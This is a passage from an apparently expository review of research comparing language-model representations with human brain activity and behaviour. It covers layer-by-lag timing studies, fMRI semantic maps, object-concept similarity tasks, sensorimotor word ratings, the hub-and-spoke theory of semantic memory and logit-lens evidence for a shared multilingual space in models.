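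*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applies extremely strict controls. Its test, L-PACT, is a series of "gates" that an apparent match must pass before it counts as structural alignment. Known positive cases pass, but none of the language-model representations that Jia examined did, and a control explained each apparent success. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its result covers only the processed data that Jia analysed, so it does not show that no model could pass. A representation may also fail because the recordings are too noisy to reveal a real similarity, which is a constant risk when the noise ceiling is 0.2 or 0.3.

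Even a score that survived every control wouldn't show how the brain arrives at the information it shares with the model. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model can predict brain activity during the processing of syntax from surface statistics about words, without doing anything like parsing. This doesn't matter for some purposes. Tuckute and colleagues needed only accurate predictions to find sentences that would raise or lower a brain response, and their model's predictions were accurate enough. For questions about mechanism, Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, recommends altering the models themselves. She points out that nobody built these systems to explain the brain, but researchers can perturb them in ways that they can't perturb a person.

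## The order of model layers and the timing of brain responses

A brain score for a whole sentence or a two-second scan combines all the brain activity in that time into one number, so it can't show what the brain did first. A transformer processes each word in a fixed series of layers, and the brain keeps responding to a word for several hundred milliseconds after the word begins. If early layers matched the early part of that response and deep layers matched the late part, this would be some evidence that the two systems go through similar steps.

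### Finding the best lag for each layer

Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, looked for such an order in ECoG recordings from nine epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. They analysed electrodes in the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, and in three areas along the temporal lobe: the middle superior temporal gyrus (close to the auditory cortex), the anterior superior temporal gyrus (further forward) and the temporal pole (at the tip).

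The researchers ran the same text through GPT-2 XL and reduced the activations of each of its 48 layers to 50 numbers per word. For each combination of electrode, layer and lag (the delay relative to the start of the word), they fitted an encoding model on nine-tenths of the words and tested it on the remaining tenth. The 161 lags ran from two seconds before the word to two seconds after it. Plotted against lag, each layer's test performance stays near zero at both ends and rises around the start of the word. Averaging over the electrodes in an area gives one curve per layer, and the layer's best lag is where that curve peaks.

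In the inferior frontal gyrus, deeper layers tended to have later peaks. Layer 5 peaked first, then layer 25, then layer 45. The correlation between layer number and best lag was 0.85, and Llama 2 gave a similar result. This correlation measures how closely the best lags follow the order of the layers. Unlike a brain score, it doesn't measure how well the layers predict the signal. It also doesn't depend on how far apart the peaks are. Four layers with peaks at 100, 125, 125 and 150 milliseconds would give a correlation of 0.95, the same as four with peaks at 100, 200, 200 and 300.

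The correlation is also less certain than it would be with 48 independent data points, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and so tend to have similar best lags. Any smooth drift in lag across layers then produces a high correlation. Goldstein and colleagues tested for significance by shuffling the layer numbers 100,000 times, but this also treats the layers as independent. Their better evidence is that the effect of depth was still significant in a statistical model that let it vary between electrodes and between patients.

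### Where the order is missing

The researchers ran the analysis separately on the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL ranked as the most likely next word and the 1,808 that were not among its top five guesses. The table gives the rank correlation between layer number and best lag.

| Area | Electrodes | Predicted words | Unpredicted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus | 28 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
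| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The middle superior temporal gyrus shows no order, perhaps because it responds to speech sounds more than to whole words. In the anterior part, the order holds only for words that the model predicted. The temporal pole has the widest spread of best lags, from about 100 milliseconds before the word for the first layer to about 400 after it for the last, but only six electrodes contribute to that result. (In *Author Correction* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2026), the researchers replaced some wrongly drawn plots of these areas. The results did not change.)

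For comparison, Goldstein and colleagues replaced the model's layers with four traditional linguistic levels: speech sounds, word parts, grammar and word meaning. These features predicted the signal less well than the model did, and their best lags showed no significant order. But with only four points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.9 to be significant even in a one-sided test, so the comparison could easily have missed a real order.

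### The influence of neighbouring words

For each word in the podcast, the researchers used the activations that GPT-2 XL computed at the previous word, since a listener hasn't yet heard a word when it starts. In "the monkey ate the banana", they would pair the brain's response to "banana" with the activations at the second "the". At that position, the early layers mostly carry information about "the", and the late layers carry the model's prediction of the next word. So the early layers' match with brain activity might peak earlier simply because the person heard "the" before "banana".

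Goldstein and colleagues tested this by building artificial layers that mixed the first and last layers in gradually changing proportions. The real layers followed the order of the lags more closely than these mixtures did. This rules out a steady linear blend of the two words, but not an uneven one in which information about the next word builds up mainly near the end. The words the model failed to predict provide a more informative test. When the model's guess is wrong, its late layers contain less information about the word the person hears, so if the order came only from the guess, it should weaken or vanish for these words. It vanished in the anterior superior temporal gyrus but not in the inferior frontal gyrus, which suggests that something besides the guess contributes to the order there.

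Peaks before the start of a word could mean that the brain is anticipating the word or that it is still processing earlier ones, and Goldstein and colleagues leave this open. In 2022, Goldstein's group had argued for anticipation in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*. They gave every word a random vector, so the vectors held no information about which words go together. Using these vectors, they could still predict brain activity before a word began, even after removing word pairs that occurred more than once.

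Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) dispute that interpretation in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*. Upcoming words in natural speech are statistically related to the words before them, and this alone may be enough to produce the effect. Antonello (2026) raises the same possibility in a commentary on their work, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* Even a random vector assigned to "banana" identifies the word, and "banana" follows some kinds of words more often than others, so a regression could learn the brain's usual response to the words that tend to come before it. The earliest peaks are therefore poor evidence that the brain predicts words as the model does.

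### Recurrent models, model size and context

Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, looked for the same order in many more models, 22 in total. They used MEG recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. Their regression ran in the opposite direction, predicting a layer's activations from the MEG signal at each moment, and they sampled nine layers per model. When they averaged the times of best prediction across nine of the models, the correlation with layer depth was 0.99. GPT-2 XL had the lowest correlation of the nine, at 0.85. The three listeners showed similar patterns, but three people are too few to show how the pattern varies across a population.

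The match between layer order and the timing of brain responses doesn't depend on attention. It also appeared in Mamba, which has no attention heads and compresses the preceding text into a running summary of fixed size, and in RecurrentGemma, another recurrent model. Untrained models didn't show it, and neither did BERT or RoBERTa, which use the text on both sides of a word. BERT and RoBERTa still matched the MEG signal about as well overall as the other models, so a model can have a good brain score without its layers matching the order of brain responses.

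The correlation was generally higher for larger models and longer contexts. In the Pythia family, whose models differ only in size, it rose from a non-significant 0.44 with 14 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model's matrices) to 0.96 with 12 billion. For a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, it was 0.19 when the model saw each word without context and 0.93 when it saw 1,000 words, with most of the gain coming in the first 50 words. Increasing model size to 70 billion parameters brought no major improvement.

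Raugel and colleagues also checked whether the order comes from word prediction. The correlation was 0.92 for the quarter of words to which Llama 3 gave the highest probability and 0.83 for the quarter to which it gave the lowest, a difference that was not significant. They conclude that the brain and the models share a "computational path" as well as similar representations. They can't say whether model size and context length produce the order directly or by making the model better at language. When they lengthened the context, word-prediction accuracy and the strength of the order rose together, but the two were not significantly related across models of different sizes.

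### Layers and brain areas in fMRI

fMRI is too slow to separate the stages of a response to one word, so researchers who use it usually test a spatial version of the idea. If a model's depth corresponds to the brain's hierarchy, early layers should best predict areas near the senses, and deep layers should best predict areas that integrate meaning over longer stretches.

Lei, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?*, compared 14 models with brain scans of Mandarin speakers listening to *The Little Prince*. Middle layers usually predicted brain activity best, and models that did better on a sentence-understanding task also predicted it better (r = 0.60). The researchers conclude that improvements in performance push models toward "brain-like hierarchies", but their results don't establish this, because a peak in the middle layers shows which depth fits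 best overall, not whether the order of the layers matches the order of brain responses.

The task is also a doubtful measure of understanding. It tests whether a model's vector for a Chinese sentence is closer to the vector of the correct English translation than to those of four altered versions. In the researchers' example, one version counted as wrong only replaces "animal" with "beast". Guessing would score 20%. The best model scored 31.4%, and several scored below 20%.

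Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, combined the same Mandarin dataset with scans of English and French listeners, 112 people in all. They tested their regressions on whole ten-minute runs held out from fitting, which avoids the leak that shuffled splits cause. Their main model, a 12-layer multilingual BERT, significantly predicted activity in many of the same areas in all three languages, but the scores were low, averaging below 0.04 in every large brain network.

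The spatial hierarchy did not appear. For most pairs of layers, most of the 416 brain regions showed no significant difference in score, even though the activations changed considerably between layers. The best layer for each region also followed no consistent progression. Early layers did best in part of the temporal lobe for Mandarin, in frontal regions for English, and in occipital regions (which mainly process vision) for French. GPT-2 and the larger model Mistral showed no simple progression either, though Mistral's layers differed more in some regions.

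Yang and colleagues then tested two other explanations for why some layers predict brain responses better than others. One is that those layers predict words better, which would give them lower surprisal. The other is that they compress information more, which the researchers measured by intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. Neither measure followed the brain scores, which were highest in the middle layers. Surprisal fell steadily with depth, and intrinsic dimensionality peaked at layer 10.

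FastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, predicted brain activity at least as well as multilingual BERT. In 46 brain regions, though, BERT's last layer explained activity that its own context-free input vectors could not, so context did add something. The simple language of *The Little Prince* may have limited how much context could add.

These findings are evidence against the idea that successive model layers correspond to successive areas along a route through the cortex. They have little bearing on the timing results, because Goldstein and colleagues found an order over time within single areas, at a timescale that fMRI blurs, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Multilingual BERT is also similar to the models in which Raugel and colleagues found no temporal order, and it received only the current sentence as context, about 15 words on average.

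### Shared steps or added context

A simpler explanation for the matching order is that both the model and the listener start with a word and end with that word in its context. A left-to-right model is built to start from a vector for the current word alone and can add context at every layer, so its deeper layers tend to contain more context. A listener has to start recognising a word before fitting it into the sentence. Two processes that share this order will tend to correlate, whatever happens in between.

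Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, provide evidence for this gradient on the model's side. They recorded EEG from 19 electrodes while one person read for about 51 hours. For each layer of Llama 3.1, they trained a separate decoder to match half-second stretches of EEG with that layer's activations. Decoders trained on the first one or two layers were best at identifying individual words, while those trained on deeper layers were worse at this but better at identifying the passage. However, even a single half-second stretch contained information about the passage. The brain apparently carries context over from earlier words, so the late response must reflect the combination of the new word with that context. The experiment had only one participant and didn't measure timing within the half-second.

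Most of what Raugel and colleagues found fits the simpler explanation. The order disappears without context and remains when recurrence replaces attention. BERT seems to be an exception because it also adds context layer by layer, but its context includes words that the listener hasn't heard yet. The smallest Pythia model is harder to explain, because it reads from left to right and mixes in context at every layer, yet shows no reliable order. So adding context is not enough, and a model probably also has to learn to use it well. With that condition added, the simpler explanation accounts for the results about as well as shared steps do. Under either explanation, the timing evidence is relevant to composition, since it concerns how a word combines with the words before it.

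Goldstein and colleagues point out that a transformer passes a word through separate layers, while an area such as the inferior frontal gyrus goes through its sequence of responses over time in the same tissue. They suggest that recurrent circuits, which feed an area's output back into it, may be a better model of this. Mamba is not a test of this suggestion, because its recurrence runs from one word to the next and each word still passes through a stack of layers.

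Better evidence for shared steps would come from operations whose order is not fixed in advance. To understand "The dog chased the cat until it reached the bank", a reader has to work out what "it" refers to and which kind of bank this is, and could do either first. If models and brains resolved many such pairs of questions in the same order, the simpler explanation would not easily account for it. A correlation between layers and lags can't provide this evidence, because it could be high even if the two systems resolved every pair in opposite orders. This may be difficult to test because, as Goldstein and colleagues note, what a layer does can change with the input and the length of the context.

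## Word and object concepts in models and in the brain

An encoding model gives every voxel a set of weights, one per feature, that indicate which kinds of words the voxel responds to. Huth, de Heer and colleagues used such weights to map word meaning across the cortex in *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex* (2016). Seven people, including two of the researchers, listened to more than two hours of autobiographical stories in an fMRI scanner.

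The features came entirely from text. For each word, the researchers counted how often it appears within 15 words of each of 985 common words, such as "above", "worry" and "mother", in a large collection of books, Wikipedia pages and Reddit comments. Words with related meanings tend to have similar counts. The counts for "month" and "week" correlate at 0.74, and those for "month" and "tall" at −0.22. The regression also included the rate of words and the sounds of speech. It predicted activity in large parts of the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes for a story that the researchers had not used to fit it.

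Huth and colleagues then looked for the main ways voxels' weights differ, and found about four that the listeners shared. The most important one separates words about people and social life from words about perception, quantity and place. "Child", "despised" and "lethal" are at the social end, and "fingers", "four" and "stadium" are at the other. The researchers could not easily interpret the third and fourth.

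Their final atlas has 77 areas in the left hemisphere and 63 in the right that respond to particular kinds of words. In the parietal lobe, for example, areas that respond most to social words lie next to areas that respond most to numbers, visual words or words about touch. The near-symmetry is surprising because studies of brain damage suggest that word meaning depends mostly on the left hemisphere. The layout was similar in all seven people, possibly because of inborn wiring or because they all grew up in Western industrial societies. The atlas is incomplete at the front of the temporal lobe, where fMRI signals are poor.

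*Connecting concepts in the brain by mapping cortical representations of semantic relations* describes an encoding model based on another kind of word vector, word2vec, which learns 300 numbers per word by predicting neighbouring words. The model predicted 19 people's fMRI responses to stories, so even simple statistics about which words occur together carry some of the information in the brain's response to speech. But because fMRI is slow, a response to the word "mother" is hard to tell apart from a response to a passage about a family.

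### Neurons that respond to kinds of meaning

A voxel also can't show whether single cells specialise. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, recorded 287 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of 13 patients who were awake for surgery to implant deep brain stimulators. Each patient listened to about 130 sentences in random order. The researchers sorted the words into nine groups by clustering their word2vec vectors: actions, states, objects, food, animals, nature, people and family, names, and relations of space and time. They then compared each neuron's firing across the nine groups, measured from 100 to 500 milliseconds after the start of each word.

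They found 48 neurons, or 17%, whose firing distinguished at least one group from the rest. Chance alone should produce about 14 at their threshold. Most of these neurons preferred a single group, but only partially. On an index from 0 (the same response to every group) to 1 (a response to one group only), they averaged 0.32 with one type of electrode and 0.42 with the other. A decoder that used all 48 neurons identified the group of a new word 36% of the time, against 11% by chance. In three patients, a decoder trained on the sentences also worked on short stories, with 28% accuracy from only nine neurons.

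Two experiments tested whether the neurons respond to meaning or only to sound. In the first, responses differed more between "son" and "sun", which sound identical, than between "son" and "dad", which sound different but have similar meanings. In the second, seven patients heard the sentences' words in scrambled order. The average index among nine selective neurons fell from 0.34 to 0.19, so the neurons' preferences depend partly on the surrounding sentence. A transformer's word vectors also depend on context, though Jamali and colleagues did not compare the neurons with a transformer.

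Context also makes the decoding harder to interpret. Accuracy was 26% for the tenth of words that were easiest to predict from the sentence so far, and 10%, no better than chance, for the tenth that were hardest. Jamali and colleagues conclude that the neurons track the sentence. A simpler explanation may be that the response to the preceding words already contained some of the information about a predictable word. The same dependence between successive words weakens claims that the brain predicts upcoming words.

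The neurons' firing also tended to differ more for words that were further apart in the vector space, but the correlation was only 0.17. These findings come from a small part of the prefrontal cortex and concern broad groups such as "food". It is still unknown how neurons distinguish a carrot from a cake or build the meaning of a phrase.

### Which object is the odd one out?

Another way to compare concepts is to ask people and models the same questions. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) introduced a task in which people see photographs of three objects and choose the one least like the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing the first two. People pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but if the third object is wine, they may pair the milk with the wine. The task covers 1,854 objects. According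 to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), the human dataset has grown to 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million such judgements from models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5, which works with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. The 1,854 objects form more than a billion possible triplets, so the sample covers less than 0.5% of them. To generalise to the rest, the researchers needed a compact description of each object.

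They used a method called sparse positive similarity embedding. It gives each object i a list of numbers xᵢ, none of them negative, and multiplies two lists together to get the similarity of two objects. For objects i, j and k:

probability that k is the odd one out = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)]

Suppose there are two dimensions, food and drink, and that a tomato scores (2, 0), milk and wine each score (1, 2), and a table scores (0, 0). The similarity of tomato and milk is 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2, and each has a similarity of 0 to the table. The formula gives the table a 79% probability of being the odd one out. If wine replaces the table, the similarity of milk and wine is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and the tomato has a 91% probability of being the odd one out.

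Researchers don't specify the dimensions in advance. An algorithm starts with random numbers and adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, while a penalty on large values pushes most of the numbers to zero. Each object then scores high on only a few dimensions, and researchers name each dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

Du and colleagues obtained 66 dimensions, including one for animals and one for fine-grained patterns. The dimensions grouped objects much as the human ones do and aligned with activity in brain areas that respond to bodies, faces and places. The researchers conclude that the models' object concepts share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical to them. The behavioural evidence for the similarities is stronger than the brain evidence, because these brain areas respond to broad categories. Any system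 that separates people and animals from buildings should therefore match them to some extent.

The researchers inferred these "model embeddings" from answers, not activations, and a set of answers can look human without reflecting a stable organisation inside the model. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) gives an example from GPT-3. The distances between concepts derived from its odd-one-out choices accounted for 80% of the variance in those derived from people's choices. But when the distances were derived from other tasks, such as listing features or rating pairs, GPT-3's results changed considerably with the task, while people's stayed much the same. Newer models may be more consistent, but a single task can't establish that.

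Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, also relied on models' answers. They asked models that take images to rate the similarity of pairs of natural objects, then arranged the objects in a space so that the distances matched the ratings. The axes of this space corresponded closely to those of human perception. This extends the agreement between models and people from categories to appearance, though these models were given images of the objects.

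Activations provide a more direct test. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) derived representations of concepts from language models such as Llama 3 70B and used them to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were better than guessing, which would score 33%, but below the noise ceiling of 67.67%. The ceiling is well under 100% because people often disagree. People had judged photographs, so the representations contained some information about how objects compare when people look at them.

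### Predicting responses to photographs from descriptions

Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, used language-model activations to predict activity in the visual system. Eight people each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes over 30 to 40 sessions in a powerful fMRI scanner. Each photograph came with five descriptions written by other people. The researchers put these descriptions through MPNet, a transformer fine-tuned to produce one vector of 768 numbers for a whole sentence, and averaged the five vectors for each photograph.

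Both an encoding model and RSA showed that activity across the higher visual areas matched these vectors. For many voxels, the encoding model predicted activity about as well as the other seven participants' responses did. It also made sensible predictions for sentences that weren't paired with a photograph. It predicted more activity in areas that respond most strongly to faces and bodies for "Man with a beard smiling at the camera", and in areas that respond most strongly to places for a sentence about a beautiful landscape. The researchers also ran the regression backwards, predicting a vector from brain activity, and looked up the closest of 3.1 million captions. That caption often accurately described what the person had seen.

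Doerig and colleagues found that vectors for whole descriptions matched brain activity better than a list of the objects in the photograph, the verbs alone, or the average of separate vectors for each word. Whole descriptions also matched better than the nouns alone everywhere except in the early visual cortex. The researchers conclude that the match depends on the model's ability to combine the words of a description.

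However, MPNet combines the words only loosely. Scrambling the words of a description hardly changed its vector (the average correlation with the original was 0.91), and the scrambled versions matched brain activity about as well as the originals. The vector seems to capture the kind of scene that contains a person, a dog and grass, but much less about who is doing what to whom. Kauf and colleagues similarly found that word order contributed little to the match between GPT-2 XL and brain activity in people reading sentences.

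Doerig and colleagues call the result striking because language models have no direct visual experience. MPNet has none, but people who had seen the photographs wrote the descriptions and chose what to mention. The version of MPNet in the study had also learned, partly from this same collection of captions, to give similar vectors to different descriptions of the same photograph. And the participants, who had to say whether they had seen each photograph before, may have silently described the scenes to themselves. The study therefore shows that a model organises descriptions of scenes somewhat as the visual system organises the scenes, but not that the model could work out from text what a beach looks like.

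Some of the likeness between language models and the brain may come from the scene descriptions more than from any particular model. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) collected people's judgements of how similar 100 scenes are, once from photographs and once from captions, and found that the two sets converge. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) compared six types of caption and five language models. Machine-written captions often predicted brain activity better than the human-written captions used in earlier work, and the choice of language model also mattered. Doerig and colleagues had found no significant differences between models, but they compared only models designed to produce sentence vectors.

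Captions also leave out information that the visual system keeps. Doerig and colleagues trained a vision network to predict the MPNet vector of a photograph's caption from the photograph. The network's activations matched brain activity better than the MPNet vectors did, probably because it kept visual details that no caption mentioned, such as the positions of objects. Although it was trained on only 48,000 images, it also matched brain activity better than nearly all of 13 established vision models.

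The similarity between language models and the brain doesn't extend to the order of processing. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, successive layers of vision models roughly followed the path from the back of the visual cortex towards the front, while the layers of language models given captions did not. This is to be expected if language models and the brain arrive at similar descriptions of a scene from very different starting points.

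### Ratings of what words feel, taste and look like

Similarity judgements and captions mix many aspects of meaning. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) separated these aspects by asking models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales, using the same instructions as human raters. Seven scales cover properties such as how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine something is. Six measure how much a person experiences it through a particular sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measure how much through actions of a particular body part. The human ratings came from two published collections, with 829 and 3,500 raters.

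The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned from text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images. On most of the seven general scales, the average ratings of models and people correlated above 0.5. All four models' ratings matched people's significantly less well on the sensory and motor scales. Gemini's ratings matched people's better on every general scale than on any sensory or motor scale.

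Xu and colleagues also compared each model with individual people. The table shows how much more closely two people agree with each other than a model agrees with a person, in standard deviations. Zero means the model agrees with a person as closely as another person does, and a negative number means the model agrees more closely.

| Scale | GPT-3.5 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | PaLM (text) | Gemini (text and images) |
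|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Ease of imagining | 1.60 | −0.71 | 2.14 | 0.61 |
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Hand and arm | 1.16 | −0.40 | 2.19 | 1.85 |
| Foot and leg | 1.11 | 0.18 | 2.28 | 2.16 |

Across all models, the researchers found no sign that the model did worse than another person in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the motor scales. Those six sensory and motor comparisons all involved GPT-4.

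RSA, which analyzes the scales in each group together, gave slightly different results. The two OpenAI models were barely less similar to people on sensory features than on general ones (d = −0.13), but far less similar on motor features (d = −1.87). The two Google models were far less similar on both (d = −2.46 and −2.24). The paper's summary, that agreement declines from general to sensory to motor features, therefore fits OpenAI's models better than Google's. Xu and colleagues suggest that motor features may be especially hard because people rarely describe them in words, or because they depend more on having a body.

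To estimate the effect of images, the researchers measured how strongly each scale correlates with the sight scale in human ratings (0.69 for ease of imagining, 0.01 for taste). The models with image training had improved most on the more visual scales. A scale's correlation with sight accounted for 70% of the variance in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variance in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

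Images probably helped, but we can't tell from this comparison how much. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its training images, and the table shows that the gap for taste shrank from 2.79 to 0.05, although photographs convey little about taste. Gemini improved a great deal over PaLM on ease of imagining but only slightly on sight. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of images is hard to isolate, since the companies reveal little about how they trained these models.

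### What a model can report and what it represents

The ratings and the judgements that Du and colleagues analysed are both answers, which may not use everything the activations contain. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found signs of this in much newer systems. It repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of concepts, and tested 21 models, including some frontier models. People draw on bodily sensations, emotions and social experience even for abstract words, and the models differed from them by a large and consistent margin. Yet the researchers found features related to sensation, internal states and social life in the activations of Gemma, Google's open model family. They used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that are each active only occasionally. So at least part of the gap may lie in how models use this information when they answer.

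The activation studies support the claim that text alone is enough to learn which things are alike, which broad categories they belong to and which tend to occur together in a scene. The ratings support the same claim for how pleasant or exciting people find things. The evidence for shared organisation is good at this coarse level, though fixed word vectors are enough to produce much of it.

Text is a poorer source for how things taste, smell and feel and for what people do with their bodies, but how much poorer is uncertain. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had large gaps on the sensory and motor scales, while GPT-4 came close to human agreement even on taste, which it can only have learned about from descriptions. Matching human ratings does not show that a model represents what a taste is like, because it can learn from text that people experience lemons mainly by taste and rate "lemon" accordingly.

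## One space for many languages and the brain's semantic hub

People learn about lemons by seeing, tasting and handling them, and by hearing and reading the word "lemon". They combine all of this into knowledge about one kind of fruit. A language model that learns from several languages, computer code and pictures also has to connect different forms of the same content. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the model does this by converting every form into a shared representation, much as one prominent theory says the brain does.

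### The hub-and-spoke theory

Karalyn Patterson, Matthew Lambon Ralph and their colleagues developed the hub-and-spoke theory in the 2000s. *The neural and computational bases of semantic cognition* (Lambon Ralph, Jefferies and colleagues, 2017) reviews a decade of evidence for it. The spokes are areas across the cortex that each handle one kind of information, such as how things look, how they sound or how to use them. The hub lies in the anterior temporal lobes, at the front of the temporal lobe on each side of the brain, and connects the spokes to one another.

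The hub also represents which things are similar in kind. Scallops and prawns differ in shape, texture and movement, but people who know both treat them as similar. Direct links between the senses would not easily produce this grouping, because no single sense reveals it. A network with a middle layer can learn it. *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown* describes a simulation in which Rogers and colleagues trained such a network to take one kind of information about an object, such as an elephant's outline, and produce other kinds. The middle layer came to act as a shared representation for all these kinds of information.

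The main evidence from patients comes from semantic dementia, a disease that shrinks the anterior temporal lobes on both sides. Patients gradually lose knowledge of almost every kind of thing, whether they are tested with words, pictures or sounds, though they keep simple knowledge of numbers. They do worst on unfamiliar things, atypical members of a category, and questions that need specific knowledge. A patient may be unable to tell a poodle from other dogs but still know that it is an animal. The more tissue patients have lost in this region, the worse their impairment, according to *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia*.

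These patients seem to have lost the knowledge itself. If they can't name a picture of a tiger, hearing the first sound, "t", doesn't help. But people with semantic aphasia, who have trouble controlling their use of knowledge after a stroke or other injury, can often name the tiger once they hear the "t". If the examiner misleads them with an "l", they often say "lion".

Experiments on healthy people also support the theory. Briefly disrupting the side of the anterior temporal lobe with magnetic stimulation slows judgements about all kinds of things, whereas stimulating a parietal area that stores how to handle objects mainly affects judgements about man-made ones. Ordinary fMRI has often missed the hub because its signal is poor in that part of the brain.

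Researchers still dispute whether there is a single hub, or any hub at all. *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations* (Anand, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the hub theory with "distributed-only" accounts, in which concepts arise from links among many areas. *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* raises the possibility that language, not a hub, lets people generalise across concepts. Some researchers favour the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, as the site of the hub, and in that paper's patients, shrinkage there correlated strongly with naming and word comprehension. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (Varma, 2026) cites similar evidence from Cui and colleagues, whose study of 33 patients linked the left fusiform gyrus to meaning in general and the left anterior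 temporal lobe only to abstract verbal meaning. *The degraded concept representation system in semantic dementia* (Hoffman, Jones and Lambon Ralph) argues instead that semantic dementia damages the hub first and visual knowledge later.

Researchers also dispute whether the left lobe handles verbal knowledge and the right lobe non-verbal knowledge. Evidence from patients with damage mostly on one side suggested this division, but *Unifying Divergent Conceptions in Nonfluent/Agrammatic and Semantic Primary Progressive Aphasia* points out that purely one-sided damage occurs only early in the disease. Studies of healthy people find both lobes active for both kinds of knowledge.

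Lambon Ralph and colleagues now favour a graded hub, whose centre serves all kinds of knowledge equally, while the parts nearer to the visual areas, for instance, contribute somewhat more to visual knowledge. This accommodates many of the conflicting findings but makes the theory harder to refute. *Only time will tell* suggests a test based on timing: a true hub should become active no later than the sensory and motor areas that contribute to a concept. Detailed information about meaning appears in the lower anterior temporal lobe from about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus, but this can't settle the matter without equally good timings for the sensory and motor areas. There is strong evidence that this region matters for nearly all concepts, but weaker evidence that it is the only region that does.

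### Chinese sentences and English words

To look for a similar hub in language models, Wu and colleagues took 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations. They ran them through four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2 and Llama 3, which had learned mostly from English, Baichuan 2, which had learned mostly from Chinese, and BLOOM, which had no dominant language. At each layer, they took the vector of each sentence's last token and calculated the cosine similarity of the two translations:

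cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A high value means little by itself, because even unrelated sentences can have similar vectors. The researchers therefore subtracted the average similarity of unrelated sentences from that of translations. If translations scored 0.8 and unrelated sentences 0.7, for example, the result would be 0.1. Translations were more alike than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers, and this was true of BLOOM as well.

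Their second test used the logit lens, which a writer called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the model's last step, which turns a vector into word probabilities, and applies it to an earlier layer:

p(token at layer l) = softmax[O h(l)]

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, and O is the model's final matrix, with one row per token. Vectors from all layers have the same length, so O can also be applied to a vector from a middle layer. The most probable token is the one whose row has the largest dot product with the vector. In effect, the lens shows which token the model would produce if it skipped the remaining layers.

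Suppose Llama 3 is processing the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to", and the next word is the Chinese for "write". The researchers used 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia to compare the probability of the next Chinese word with that of its English equivalent at each layer. In the early layers, neither word was more probable than chance. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the English word was more probable, although the text was Chinese. The Chinese word became more probable only at the very end.

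In Baichuan 2, by contrast, the middle layers were closer to Chinese when the input was English. In BLOOM, no language dominated the middle layers, and the closest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. So a model can represent translations similarly without using one language as the common format. Llama's lean towards English seems to come from its training data.

Wu and colleagues describe the English-trained models as "thinking" in English, which goes further than the evidence. The lens shows only which word's row best matches a vector. A model trained mostly on English may represent the concept of writing as a direction closest to the row for "write" without forming an English sentence. Both tests are consistent with a shared space, but the lens measures the model's prediction of the next word, while the comparison of translations measures how the model represents text it has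 already processed.

### Sums, code, pictures and sounds

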